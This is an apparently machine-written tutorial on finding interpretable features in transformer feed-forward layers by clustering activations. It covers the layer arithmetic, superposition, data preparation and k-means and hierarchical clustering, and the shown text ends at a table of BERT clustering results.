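# Finding interpretable features in transformer feed-forward layers by clustering activations

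## What a feed-forward layer computes and what a feature is

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. It alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token position to another, and feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from the final residual stream.

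Most of a transformer's parameters are in the feed-forward layers, which is a good reason to look there for what a model has learned. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the count as 8d² per block, against 4d² for attention, where d is the length of the residual vector, so the feed-forward share is two-thirds. Single neurons are often poor units to study, so clustering and related methods group activations in search of better ones.

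### The layer as a weighted sum

In the notation of Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, and without bias terms, the layer is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_V\,\sigma(W_K h) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Here h is the vector that the layer reads from the residual stream, usually after a normalisation step. The matrix W_K has one row k_i for each neuron, and there are typically about four times as many neurons as entries in h. Each neuron takes the dot product of its row with h, and the function σ turns the result into the neuron's activation a_i. ReLU, the simplest choice of σ, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron also has a column v_i of W_V, and the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

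A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Let the stream have two dimensions, the layer three ReLU neurons, and let h = (2, 1).

| Neuron | k | k·h | a | v | a times v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (3, 3) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |

The layer outputs (2, 2), and the stream at this token moves from (2, 1) to (4, 3). The list (2, 0, 0.5) is the vector of hidden activations. Neurons 1 and 3 move the stream equally far, although neuron 1's activation is four times neuron 3's, because v₃ is four times as long as v₁. Raw activations don't reflect this difference in length. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) corrects for it in some of its measurements by multiplying each activation by the length of its column.

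Most recent models use a slightly different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single product W_K h with two products, one of which gates the other:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_V\,[\,\mathrm{Swish}(W_G h)\odot (W_U h)\,]$$

The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the matrices their usual names: W_G is the gate projection, W_U the up projection and W_V the down projection. Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the third matrix and got better predictions than with ReLU for the same amount of computation. He had no explanation for the result and attributed it to "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families use the variant above, SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's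 Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

The output of a gated layer is still a weighted sum, with one activation and one column per neuron, but the activations can now be negative. Suppose a neuron's gate score is 2 and its up score is −1.5. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −2.6, and the neuron subtracts about 2.6 times its column from the stream. A ReLU neuron can only add a multiple of its column or contribute nothing. In a gated layer, "this neuron fires" can therefore mean that the neuron adds its column or subtracts it, and a method that needs nonnegative data cannot use the activations without transforming them first.

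### Neurons as keys and values

Geva and colleagues interpreted the original, ungated layer as a memory. Each row k_i is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and each column v_i is the value that the layer adds to the stream when the key matches. They tested this on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to describe any pattern that occurred in at least three of the prefixes.

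The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Together the patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while in the upper layers they were mostly topics. One key in layer 5 fired on text ending in "press", whether the text was about pressing a button or meeting the press, and also on some sentences about news in general. Some of a key's patterns overlap, as in this example, but an average of 3.6 is still hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron represents one concept.

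That paper's evidence on values is weaker. It multiplied each column by the model's output embedding to rank the vocabulary by how strongly the column promotes each token, then checked whether the top token matched the actual next token in the key's best example. The two almost never matched in the lower layers. Agreement rose to 3.5 percent from layer 11 upward, which is small but far above the 0.0004 percent expected from random guessing.

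Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied the same columns in a follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. Annotators looked for any concept shared among each column's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 column favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In the Wikipedia model, 55 percent of the top tokens belonged to a concept, compared with 37 percent in GPT-2. The team also cut the toxicity of generated text by almost half by increasing the weight of just ten GPT-2 columns, which is better evidence than annotation that the columns affect the model's output.

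A neuron whose output promotes a single token can still respond to more than one kind of context. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons whose output column lines up with the embedding of a single token. In GPT-2 Large, one attention head activates a neuron that promotes "number" in phrases like "debuted at number one", and a different head activates the same neuron in phrases like "passport number".

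A layer also usually acts through many neurons at once. In the Wikipedia model, 10 to 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value vector. Even a complete description of each neuron would therefore not explain how neurons combine, which is one reason to study them in groups.

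### Why single neurons disappoint

There is still a principled reason to start with neurons. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighbouring weights to match would give the same model. The hidden layer's axes are not arbitrary, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says such a space has a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't force them to.

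Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. In blinded tests, people looked briefly at neurons from ordinary transformers and could form a clear hypothesis about what the neuron responded to in 35 percent of cases. That figure would presumably be higher with slower study and lower with stricter checks.

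Polysemanticity is an observation. Superposition is a hypothesis about its cause, namely that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how that could work. Give them the directions

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are the corners of an equilateral triangle. A token that has only feature 1 produces the activation (1, 0). To read the features back, take the dot product with each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and pass the results through a ReLU. The answer is 1, 0, 0, exactly right. A token with features 1 and 2 produces their sum, (0.5, 0.87). The readings are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come back, at half strength. With all three present the directions cancel and nothing is left to read.

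The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together. If each feature occurs independently on 1 percent of tokens, only about one in a hundred of the tokens with any of the features will have two or more. We can treat the two coordinates as neurons (gated ones, since they take negative values). The first takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, and the second takes 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Both neurons are polysemantic, even though the features are distinct.

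Training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues caution that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

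A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, either. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model predicts the next token correctly for A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. In this toy case, A and B also produce identical activations, so clustering those activations could not separate them.

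All this is evidence that neurons aren't ideal units, but the alternatives may not be much better. Ye and colleagues found that plain neurons scored in a similar range to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few learned directions.

### Three things that people mean by "feature"

*Toy Models of Superposition* discusses how hard "feature" is to define and considers three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include a mixture of *cat* and *car*. The second, any property that people understand, would exclude a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might rely on but nobody has described yet. The authors lean towards the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that it is slightly circular.

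In work on extraction methods, "feature" shifts between three other meanings. It can mean a property of the text that people recognise, such as "names of weekdays", a direction or region in activation space, or a variable that the model uses, so that changing it changes what the model does next. A paper can easily identify a direction or region, label it with a property of the text, and leave readers to assume that the model uses it.

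A plausible label is weak evidence of a real feature, because people find patterns in lists of words. When Geva and colleagues gave their annotators random vectors in place of real value columns, the annotators still matched 23 percent of the top tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 16 percent in GPT-2. A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the choice of text. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) recounts an experiment on the model BERT in which researchers kept the neurons fixed, changed the dataset, and found that the apparent meanings were an illusion.

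It is just as easy to find geometric structure that the network does not use. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations to predict properties such as sentiment. The classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the neurons of one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 0.80 on a randomly initialised transformer, which has not learned to use any of these properties. Information about the input passes through even an untrained network, and a classifier can often detect it.

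It seems best to use "feature" only when all three meanings hold, to mean a property of the input that the model represents and uses, and that a person can describe. This excludes the undescribed chemical structure, which is a real drawback, but a label can't be tested unless someone can state it. Bricken and colleagues set similar criteria for a good decomposition: one should be able to say when each unit is active, its downstream effects should fit that description, and the units together should account for a good part of what the layer does. They take no position on whether models are really made of such parts or the parts are a convenient description after the fact.

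No extraction method directly produces a feature in this sense. A clustering algorithm groups activations without using information about what later layers do with them. Each group is a candidate unit until someone has tested its label and its effect.

A direction can be present in an activation to different degrees, and a single activation can contain several directions at once, as in the triangle. Each token belongs entirely to one region, so regions are poorly suited to describing tokens that combine properties.

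### The activation matrix and its two groupings

To collect the data, one runs text through the model and records the hidden activations of one layer at every token. Written side by side as columns, these vectors form a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token. Shafran and colleagues arrange it this way, while Ye and colleagues put tokens in the rows, so it pays to check which convention a paper or a piece of code follows. An invented example with four neurons and four tokens:

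| | Monday | Tuesday | coffee | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Neuron 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Neuron 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Clustering the columns groups tokens. Monday and Tuesday have nearly the same column, as do coffee and tea, so any reasonable algorithm set to find two clusters will separate weekdays from drinks. Each cluster is a region of activation space, and its mean, the centroid, is a vector of activations. Multiplying the centroid by W_V gives what the layer would add to the stream for an average member of the cluster.

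Clustering the rows groups neurons by the tokens on which they fire. This puts neurons 1 and 2 in the same group and neuron 3 in a different one. If each neuron j in a group has a weight z_j, the group also corresponds to a vector in the residual stream, the sum of the z_j v_j. Unlike a region of tokens, a group of neurons directly identifies which parts of the layer compute a feature.

Neuron 4 causes no difficulty for the column clustering because its activation is about 2 on every token. The row clustering puts each neuron into exactly one group, but neuron 4's activity is split almost evenly between weekdays and drinks, so either group misses about half of it. Matrix factorisation approximates A as a product ZY, where each column of Z is a weighted pattern of neurons and Y records how strongly each token uses each pattern. Neuron 4 can then have weight in both the weekday pattern and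 the drinks pattern.

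## Choosing and preparing the activations

Before clustering, one has to decide where in the model to read activations, which tokens to keep, and how to measure the similarity between them. A bad choice on any of these can produce tidy clusters that reflect little of what the layer computes.

### Where to read

One can record the feed-forward layer's hidden activations, its output before it is added to the residual stream, or the residual stream after the block. The same algorithms run on all three. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes one procedure for the residual stream, feed-forward layers and attention heads. But the choice affects what a cluster means and how much data there is. The figures below are for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

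| Place | Numbers per token | One million tokens at 2 bytes a number | What tokens in a cluster share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | 14,336 | 29 GB | Similar neurons firing |
| Layer output | 4,096 | 8 GB | A similar update from this layer |
| Residual stream after the block | 4,096 | 8 GB | A similar running total from all layers so far |

The hidden activations of one layer take up 14,336 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes, or about 28.7 GB. All 32 layers would take about 920 GB, so it makes sense to start with one layer, or to process activations as they arrive without storing them.

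Clustering can group the same tokens differently depending on whether it uses the hidden activations, the layer's output or the residual stream. Suppose two neurons have the same output column, (1, 0). Token A activates only the first neuron and token B only the second, both at strength 3. Their hidden activations, (3, 0) and (0, 3), are orthogonal, but the layer's output is (3, 0) for both. If the residual stream was (0, 20) at token A and (0, −20) at token B before the layer, it is (3, 20) and (3, −20) afterwards, and these two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. Clustering would separate the tokens in the hidden activations, merge them in the output, and separate them in the residual stream because of a difference that existed before this layer.

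Hidden activations are the natural choice for studying what a feed-forward layer responds to. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses them because each coordinate measures how strongly one key matches the input. Of the three options, only hidden activations have neurons as their axes, so grouping neurons requires recording them. The layer's output is better for studying what the layer contributes, because it reflects the length and direction of every column.

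Some evidence suggests that reading the hidden layer doesn't lose much information. Vijayakumar describes an experiment by Alammar, who trained classifiers to predict parts of speech from BERT's feed-forward activations and used randomly assigned tags as a control. The activations carried about as much part-of-speech information as the outputs of BERT's blocks.

A cluster in the residual stream may come from attention or from a much earlier layer. The advantage of using the stream is that it may capture concepts that span layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) cites the view that models may encode concepts through simultaneous activity in several layers. Much of the recent clustering work uses residual stream activations, including *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026), which groups them around stored examples. Its results are evidence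 about the model's state at a certain depth. They may also hold for feed-forward hidden activations, but testing this would take a separate experiment.

### Which text and which tokens

A cluster for some property can appear only if the text contains that property often enough. Rumbelow compared corpora using the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B. With the same distance threshold at layer 20, the method found 89 regions in chat, 54 in maths problems and 42 in code. At layer 4 the counts were much closer, at 58, 50 and 44. A broad corpus is suitable for a general map of a layer and a narrow one for a question about a particular domain, but we can infer little about one from results on the other.

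Context length also limits which features clustering can find. Rumbelow's general maps use passages of 128 tokens, which reduces the computation needed. Each token has at most 127 tokens before it, so the maps cannot capture features that depend on a longer stretch of a document.

Differences in word frequency can also skew the clusters. In a sample of one million tokens, a word that makes up 5 percent of the text appears 50,000 times, while a word that occurs once in 100,000 tokens appears ten times. An algorithm designed to fit most of the data will assign many of its clusters to the frequent word. Capping the number of examples of each token helps, but cluster sizes then no longer reflect how common a property is. Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents also helps, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

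The first token of each text needs special treatment. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, and an early feed-forward layer then produces huge values in a few dimensions of the residual stream. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of seven models in this position. At least 98 percent of tokens triggered the huge values in every model, and 99.77 percent did in Llama 3 8B. After that early layer, the affected vectors are almost identical once normalised, whatever the token. Later feed-forward layers take these normalised vectors as input, so their hidden activations should also be almost identical. If these tokens are left in the data, they form a tight cluster of unrelated words that share only their position.

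First-token activations also distort the averages. Suppose every passage has 128 tokens, and in one dimension the first token has the value 3,800 while the others are near zero. Sun and colleagues measured a maximum of about that size in a model they trained. The mean of that dimension is then about 30 and its standard deviation about 335, although the values of the other 127 tokens are all near zero. One should therefore remove first tokens before computing the mean.

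Removing them is not always enough. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports similar values at full stops, at newlines and, in some models, at words such as "and" and "of". *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B they appear at the special start marker if the text begins with one, and otherwise at the first full stop. It is probably safest to begin every passage with the marker, discard the marker's vector as Rumbelow does, and look for remaining vectors that are many times longer than the median.

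The last choice is whether to record activations at every token or only some. Recording every token gives the most data and suits a general map of the layer's features. For questions about whole prompts, the last token is often better, because in a left-to-right model only the last position can carry information from the entire prompt. Rumbelow used the last token to compare 1,176 harmful prompts with 1,176 benign ones, which gives only 2,352 activations per layer.

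The choice of token position can also rule out the trivial explanation that a region just groups occurrences of one word. In another of Rumbelow's experiments, the models had learned to give clues about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow recorded activations only at two fixed formatting tokens at the start of each reply. These tokens never contain the secret word, so a region for that word cannot be explained this way.

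### The shared offset and the outsized dimensions

Residual-stream activations usually share a large component, which makes them all look similar. The standard measure of similarity is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. Centring them by subtracting their mean, (10, 0), gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. Centring doesn't affect the Euclidean distance between them, which is still 2.

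The offset in real models can be this extreme. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random pairs average 0.99, two uses of a word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than the average random pair. Any similarity figure should therefore be compared with the average for random pairs in the same layer.

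Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the effect to a few dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. When they removed one of that layer's 768 dimensions, the cosines between the shortened vectors explained only 2.8 percent of the variance in the original cosines, which means that one dimension largely determined which tokens counted as similar. The large-valued dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to the first position.

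Centring removes each coordinate's mean but leaves its variance unchanged, so a coordinate with a large variance can still dominate the cosine. Take the four points (15, 1), (15, −1), (5, 1) and (5, −1), whose mean is (10, 0). After centring, the first two are (5, 1) and (5, −1), and their cosine is still 0.92 because the first coordinate is much larger than the second. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, here 5 and 1. The two points become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0, and both coordinates now count equally.

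Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by checking how well similarities between words matched human ratings. Standardising was the most reliable and improved the match everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean did little in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outsized dimensions also vary widely. Removing the seven directions of greatest variance failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing values with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardising. These are old models, and agreement with word ratings is only a rough guide to whether clusters will be useful.

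Rescaling the outsized dimensions is safer than deleting them, since it keeps whatever information they carry. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the predictions, but that isn't true of every model and task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, found that a single such dimension could complete a task with minimal error in a fine-tuned model. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found such dimensions in the last layer of many modern models, where they help to predict frequent words.

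Rumbelow's preparation is a useful reference point for the residual stream. It subtracts a fixed centre μ from each activation a and scales the result to length 1:

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a-\mu}{\lVert a-\mu\rVert}$$

For two vectors u and v of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so ranking pairs from most to least similar gives the same order with either distance or cosine. Scaling activations to length 1 deliberately discards their magnitude, on the assumption that features are directions and only the angle matters. Rumbelow did not test other distance measures.

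### Hidden activations need different treatment

This recipe needs care with hidden activations, because a zero in a ReLU layer means that the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on 1 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 0.05. Centring turns every zero into −0.05. The change is small, but the data are no longer sparse or nonnegative, properties that some methods require.

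Standardising does more damage. If a neuron fires at a constant strength on a fraction p of tokens, its standardised value when it fires is

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

A neuron's scaled value when it fires depends only on how rarely it fires, not on how strongly. A neuron that fires on 1 percent of tokens gets a value of about 10, and one that fires on a single token in 10,000 gets about 100. A neuron that rarely fires and hardly affects the output can therefore dominate the distance between two tokens.

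For ReLU layers, a more sensible starting point is to keep the zeros, multiply each activation by the length of its neuron's column, as Ye and colleagues did, and use cosine without centring. Neurons that are inactive on both tokens then don't affect the cosine. Neurons that fire on nearly every token still create an offset. In the four-neuron matrix of the previous section, the cosine between "Monday" and "coffee" is 0.31, and removing neuron 4 lowers it to 0.03. If random pairs have a high average cosine, some centring is worth trying.

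In layers with smooth activation functions, exact zeros are rare, so it is less clear when a neuron counts as active. Lin and colleagues ranked the neurons by absolute value at each moment of speech and counted the top 1 percent as active, about 31 of the 3,072 in a layer. A gated layer would need a version of this method that keeps the sign, since its neurons can subtract their columns as well as add them.

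Whether to scale the activations to the same length is harder to decide. The hidden activations (4, 2) and (0.4, 0.2) become identical when scaled to length 1, although the layer adds ten times as much to the residual stream for the first. Scaling also gives full weight to tokens on which no neuron fires strongly, and the directions of those vectors may be mostly noise. Without scaling, however, the clusters can reflect length more than direction. A reasonable compromise is to cluster by direction, leave out the very shortest vectors, and save each vector's length to compare with the clusters afterwards.

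### Signs of bad preparation

Most of these mistakes leave visible traces, provided that one has saved the word, position, document and vector length for every activation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster holds most of the tokens | A shared offset | Average cosine of random pairs |
| Clusters follow position or punctuation | First tokens or outsized dimensions | Positions and words in each cluster |
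| Clusters follow vector length | Distances between unscaled vectors | Median length in each cluster |
| Each cluster contains a single word | Frequent words, or rare neurons inflated by standardising | Number of distinct words in each cluster |

The clustering algorithm can also produce a giant cluster. Rumbelow found that when cluster centres moved to the running mean of their members, some drifted towards the dataset mean and absorbed most of the activations. Pooling activations from several layers can also group them by length. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports such growth across the 48 layers of GPT-2-XL, so clustering raw vectors pooled from several layers may mostly sort them by layer.

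Single-word clusters are not always an error. Ethayarajh found that a word's activations in different contexts become less alike in higher layers, so single-word clusters are less surprising in lower layers. To see whether these clusters reflect anything beyond the word itself, one can subtract each word's average activation and cluster what remains.

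## Clustering tokens with k-means, trees and leader clustering

K-means groups tokens by their activations into a number of clusters chosen in advance. Hierarchical clustering builds a tree of clusters within clusters, and leader clustering requires a distance below which two activations count as similar. Most of the published results again come from the residual stream.

### K-means

K-means looks for k centroids that make the total squared distance between activations and their centroids as small as possible. If C_j is the j-th cluster and μ_j its mean, the quantity to minimise is

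$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

There are far too many possible groupings to check them all, so the standard algorithm starts from a guess and improves it:

1. Choose k starting centroids, often k of the activations themselves.
2. Assign each activation to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of its members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no activation changes cluster.

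Neither step can increase J, so the algorithm always stops. It doesn't always stop at the best grouping.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four tokens produce the activations (4, 0), (5, 1), (0, 4) and (1, 5). The first neuron fires strongly on the first two tokens and the second neuron on the other two. Let k = 2 and start the centroids at (4, 0) and (0, 4). The point (5, 1) is at a squared distance of 2 from the first centroid and 34 from the second, so it joins the first. Likewise, (1, 5) joins the second. The centroids move to (4.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 4.5). On the next pass no token changes cluster, so the algorithm stops with J = 2.

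A different start gives a much worse answer. With centroids at (4, 0) and (5, 1), the point (0, 4) is at squared distances of 32 and 34, so it joins (4, 0), while (1, 5) joins (5, 1). The centroids move to (2, 2) and (3, 3). Every token is now at a squared distance of 8 from its own centroid and 10 from the other, so the clusters stop changing and J stays at 32. This solution groups the tokens by how strongly the neurons fire, regardless of which neuron it is. In this example, scaling the activations to length 1 beforehand lets k-means find the right grouping on its second pass from the same start.

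Two of the six possible pairs of starting tokens lead to the bad answer, so a random start fails one time in three. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the lowest J. Ten random starts would all fail here only about once in 59,000 tries. Another remedy, k-means++, gives better starting points by choosing each new centroid from the tokens with probability proportional to the token's squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If the first choice is (4, 0), the other tokens are at squared distances of 2, 32 and 34, so the probability of choosing (5, 1) next is 2/68, or about 3 percent.

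On real activations, k-means can get stuck in many different local optima, and two runs rarely give identical clusters. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, used ten restarts. *Cluster Paths* (2025), which applies k-means to vision networks, combines ten restarts with k-means++. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) repeats its k-means baseline with three random seeds because the results depend on the starting centroids. A cluster that appears in only one run probably depends more on those centroids than on the model.

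### How many clusters, and which ones k-means misses

J alone is not enough to choose k, because more clusters always allow a lower J. In the four-token example, the best J is 34 for one cluster, 2 for two, 1 for three and 0 for four. The elbow method picks the k where the curve of J against k flattens, which is clearly k = 2 here. The silhouette method picks the k with the highest average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over all points, where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster.

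Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* that neither method of choosing k worked reliably on BERT. One likely reason is that language has structure at many scales, so there may be no single correct k. For example, a good cluster of decimal numbers can contain smaller good clusters of percentages and sums of money. Dalvi and colleagues settled on 1,000 clusters for about 210,000 tokens, which kept down the number of clusters with over 1,000 tokens or fewer than five distinct words. *Cluster Paths* uses a more principled rule where the network has a clear task. It tries a range of values and takes the smallest k at which a measure of faithfulness to the network's decisions stops improving.

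K-means also tends to miss rare properties. Suppose 10,000 tokens share a common property and lie at an average squared distance of 1 from their centroid, while ten tokens share a rare property and lie at a squared distance of 100 from the nearest centroid. Using one more centroid to split the common group, reducing its average squared distance to 0.8, would lower J by 2,000, while placing that centroid in the rare group would lower J by at most 1,000. K-means will therefore split the common group, even though the rare group is far more distinct.

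*Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) documents this bias in a related problem, finding recurring word-like units without labels. In any language, a few words account for much of the usage and most words are rare, but k-means produced clusters of similar sizes. Methods that build clusters from the bottom up recovered more of the distinct words in all three languages tested. The features of a language model plausibly vary in frequency in a similar way, although the experiment did not examine a language model.

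### Building a tree

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with every token as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until only one is left. The most common rule, Ward's criterion, chooses the merge that increases J the least. Merging clusters a and b, with n_a and n_b members, increases it by

$$\Delta J = \frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}\,\lVert \mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^2$$

For the four tokens above, merging (4, 0) with (5, 1) raises the total squared distance to cluster means by 1, and so does merging (0, 4) with (1, 5). Merging the resulting pairs raises it by 32. The jump from 1 to 32 suggests cutting the tree just before the last merge, which leaves the two correct clusters. With no random start, the method gives the same tree every time (apart from ties). It can still produce bad clusters because it never undoes a merge.

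The tree also shows how clusters relate to each other, which first made it attractive for studying networks. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a state forward, to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. Hierarchical clustering of its activations produced a tree that separated nouns from verbs. It also divided the nouns into animate and inanimate, and the verbs into those that require a direct object, those that can take one and those that never do. Elman had not given the network any of these categories, but words that predict similar next words had ended up with similar activations.

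Elman's vocabulary was tiny. The method compares every pair of tokens, so the computation and memory it needs grow quickly with the number of tokens. The distance matrix for 200,000 tokens has 40 billion entries, and Dalvi and colleagues estimate that it needs about 400 GB of memory. A million tokens would need 25 times as much, or about 10 TB.

### What the trees found in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues clustered the initial word embeddings and the output of each block of BERT, a 12-layer model from 2018, rather than the hidden activations of its feed-forward layers. They began with 250,000 news sentences, about 5 million tokens, and reduced them to about 210,000 tokens by removing grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. They then built a Ward tree for each layer and cut it into 1,000 clusters.

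Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer alongside the original sentences and judged 243 (87 percent) meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters would make sense if merged with their neighbours in the tree. The two clusters of decimal numbers, one for percentages and one for money, were neighbours. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" with "moms" and "granny", even where the sentence did not indicate anyone's sex.

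The 87 percent has no baseline, since the annotators saw only real clusters, and people also find patterns in random material, as Geva and colleagues' experiment with random vectors showed. Filtering the data also helped raise the figure. An average cluster had 210 tokens, and no word could occur more than ten times, so it had to contain at least 21 different words. This rules out clusters of a single repeated word, which are common in unfiltered data, but it also means that the study provides no evidence about frequent words.

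A stricter measure is to compare the clusters with existing categories. Dalvi and colleagues counted a cluster as a match if at least 90 percent of its tokens had the same label. By that standard, 30 percent of the last layer's clusters matched a part of speech, 23 percent a pattern of capitalisation and 10 percent a semantic tag. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the part-of-speech figure to 50 percent. A cluster can fail this test and still be meaningful. For example, one cluster contained both singular and plural nouns for foods and plants, which no single part-of-speech tag describes.

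Clusters based on shared strings of letters dominated the embedding layer and became rarer in higher layers, while clusters that matched parts of speech and other grammatical categories were mostly in the middle and upper layers. Geva and colleagues similarly found that feed-forward keys respond to shallow patterns in lower layers, but the keys in their higher layers responded mostly to topics.

Dalvi and colleagues first assigned new tokens to the cluster with the nearest centroid, but the clusters were irregular in shape and the assignments were inaccurate. A classifier trained on the annotated clusters did better, with a precision of 75 percent on held-out data. An irregular cluster may have few members near its mean, so its centroid may be a poor summary of it.

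### K-means against trees

Hawasly and colleagues compared the algorithms on BERT models that they had fine-tuned to label words, for example with parts of speech. They again used the output of whole blocks, now with 600 clusters. They measured alignment, the share of clusters in which at least 95 percent of the words belong to one human category, and coverage, the share of human categories that match at least one cluster. They also tested a two-stage method. A quick leader pass first reduces the data to 220,000 to 250,000 averaged points, and Ward clustering then builds a tree from them.

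The results below are for parts of speech in the last layer. The costs are averages over the last three layers.

| Method | Tokens | Alignment | Coverage | Processor time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward tree | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2% | 60.0% | – | – |
| Leader pass, then tree | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
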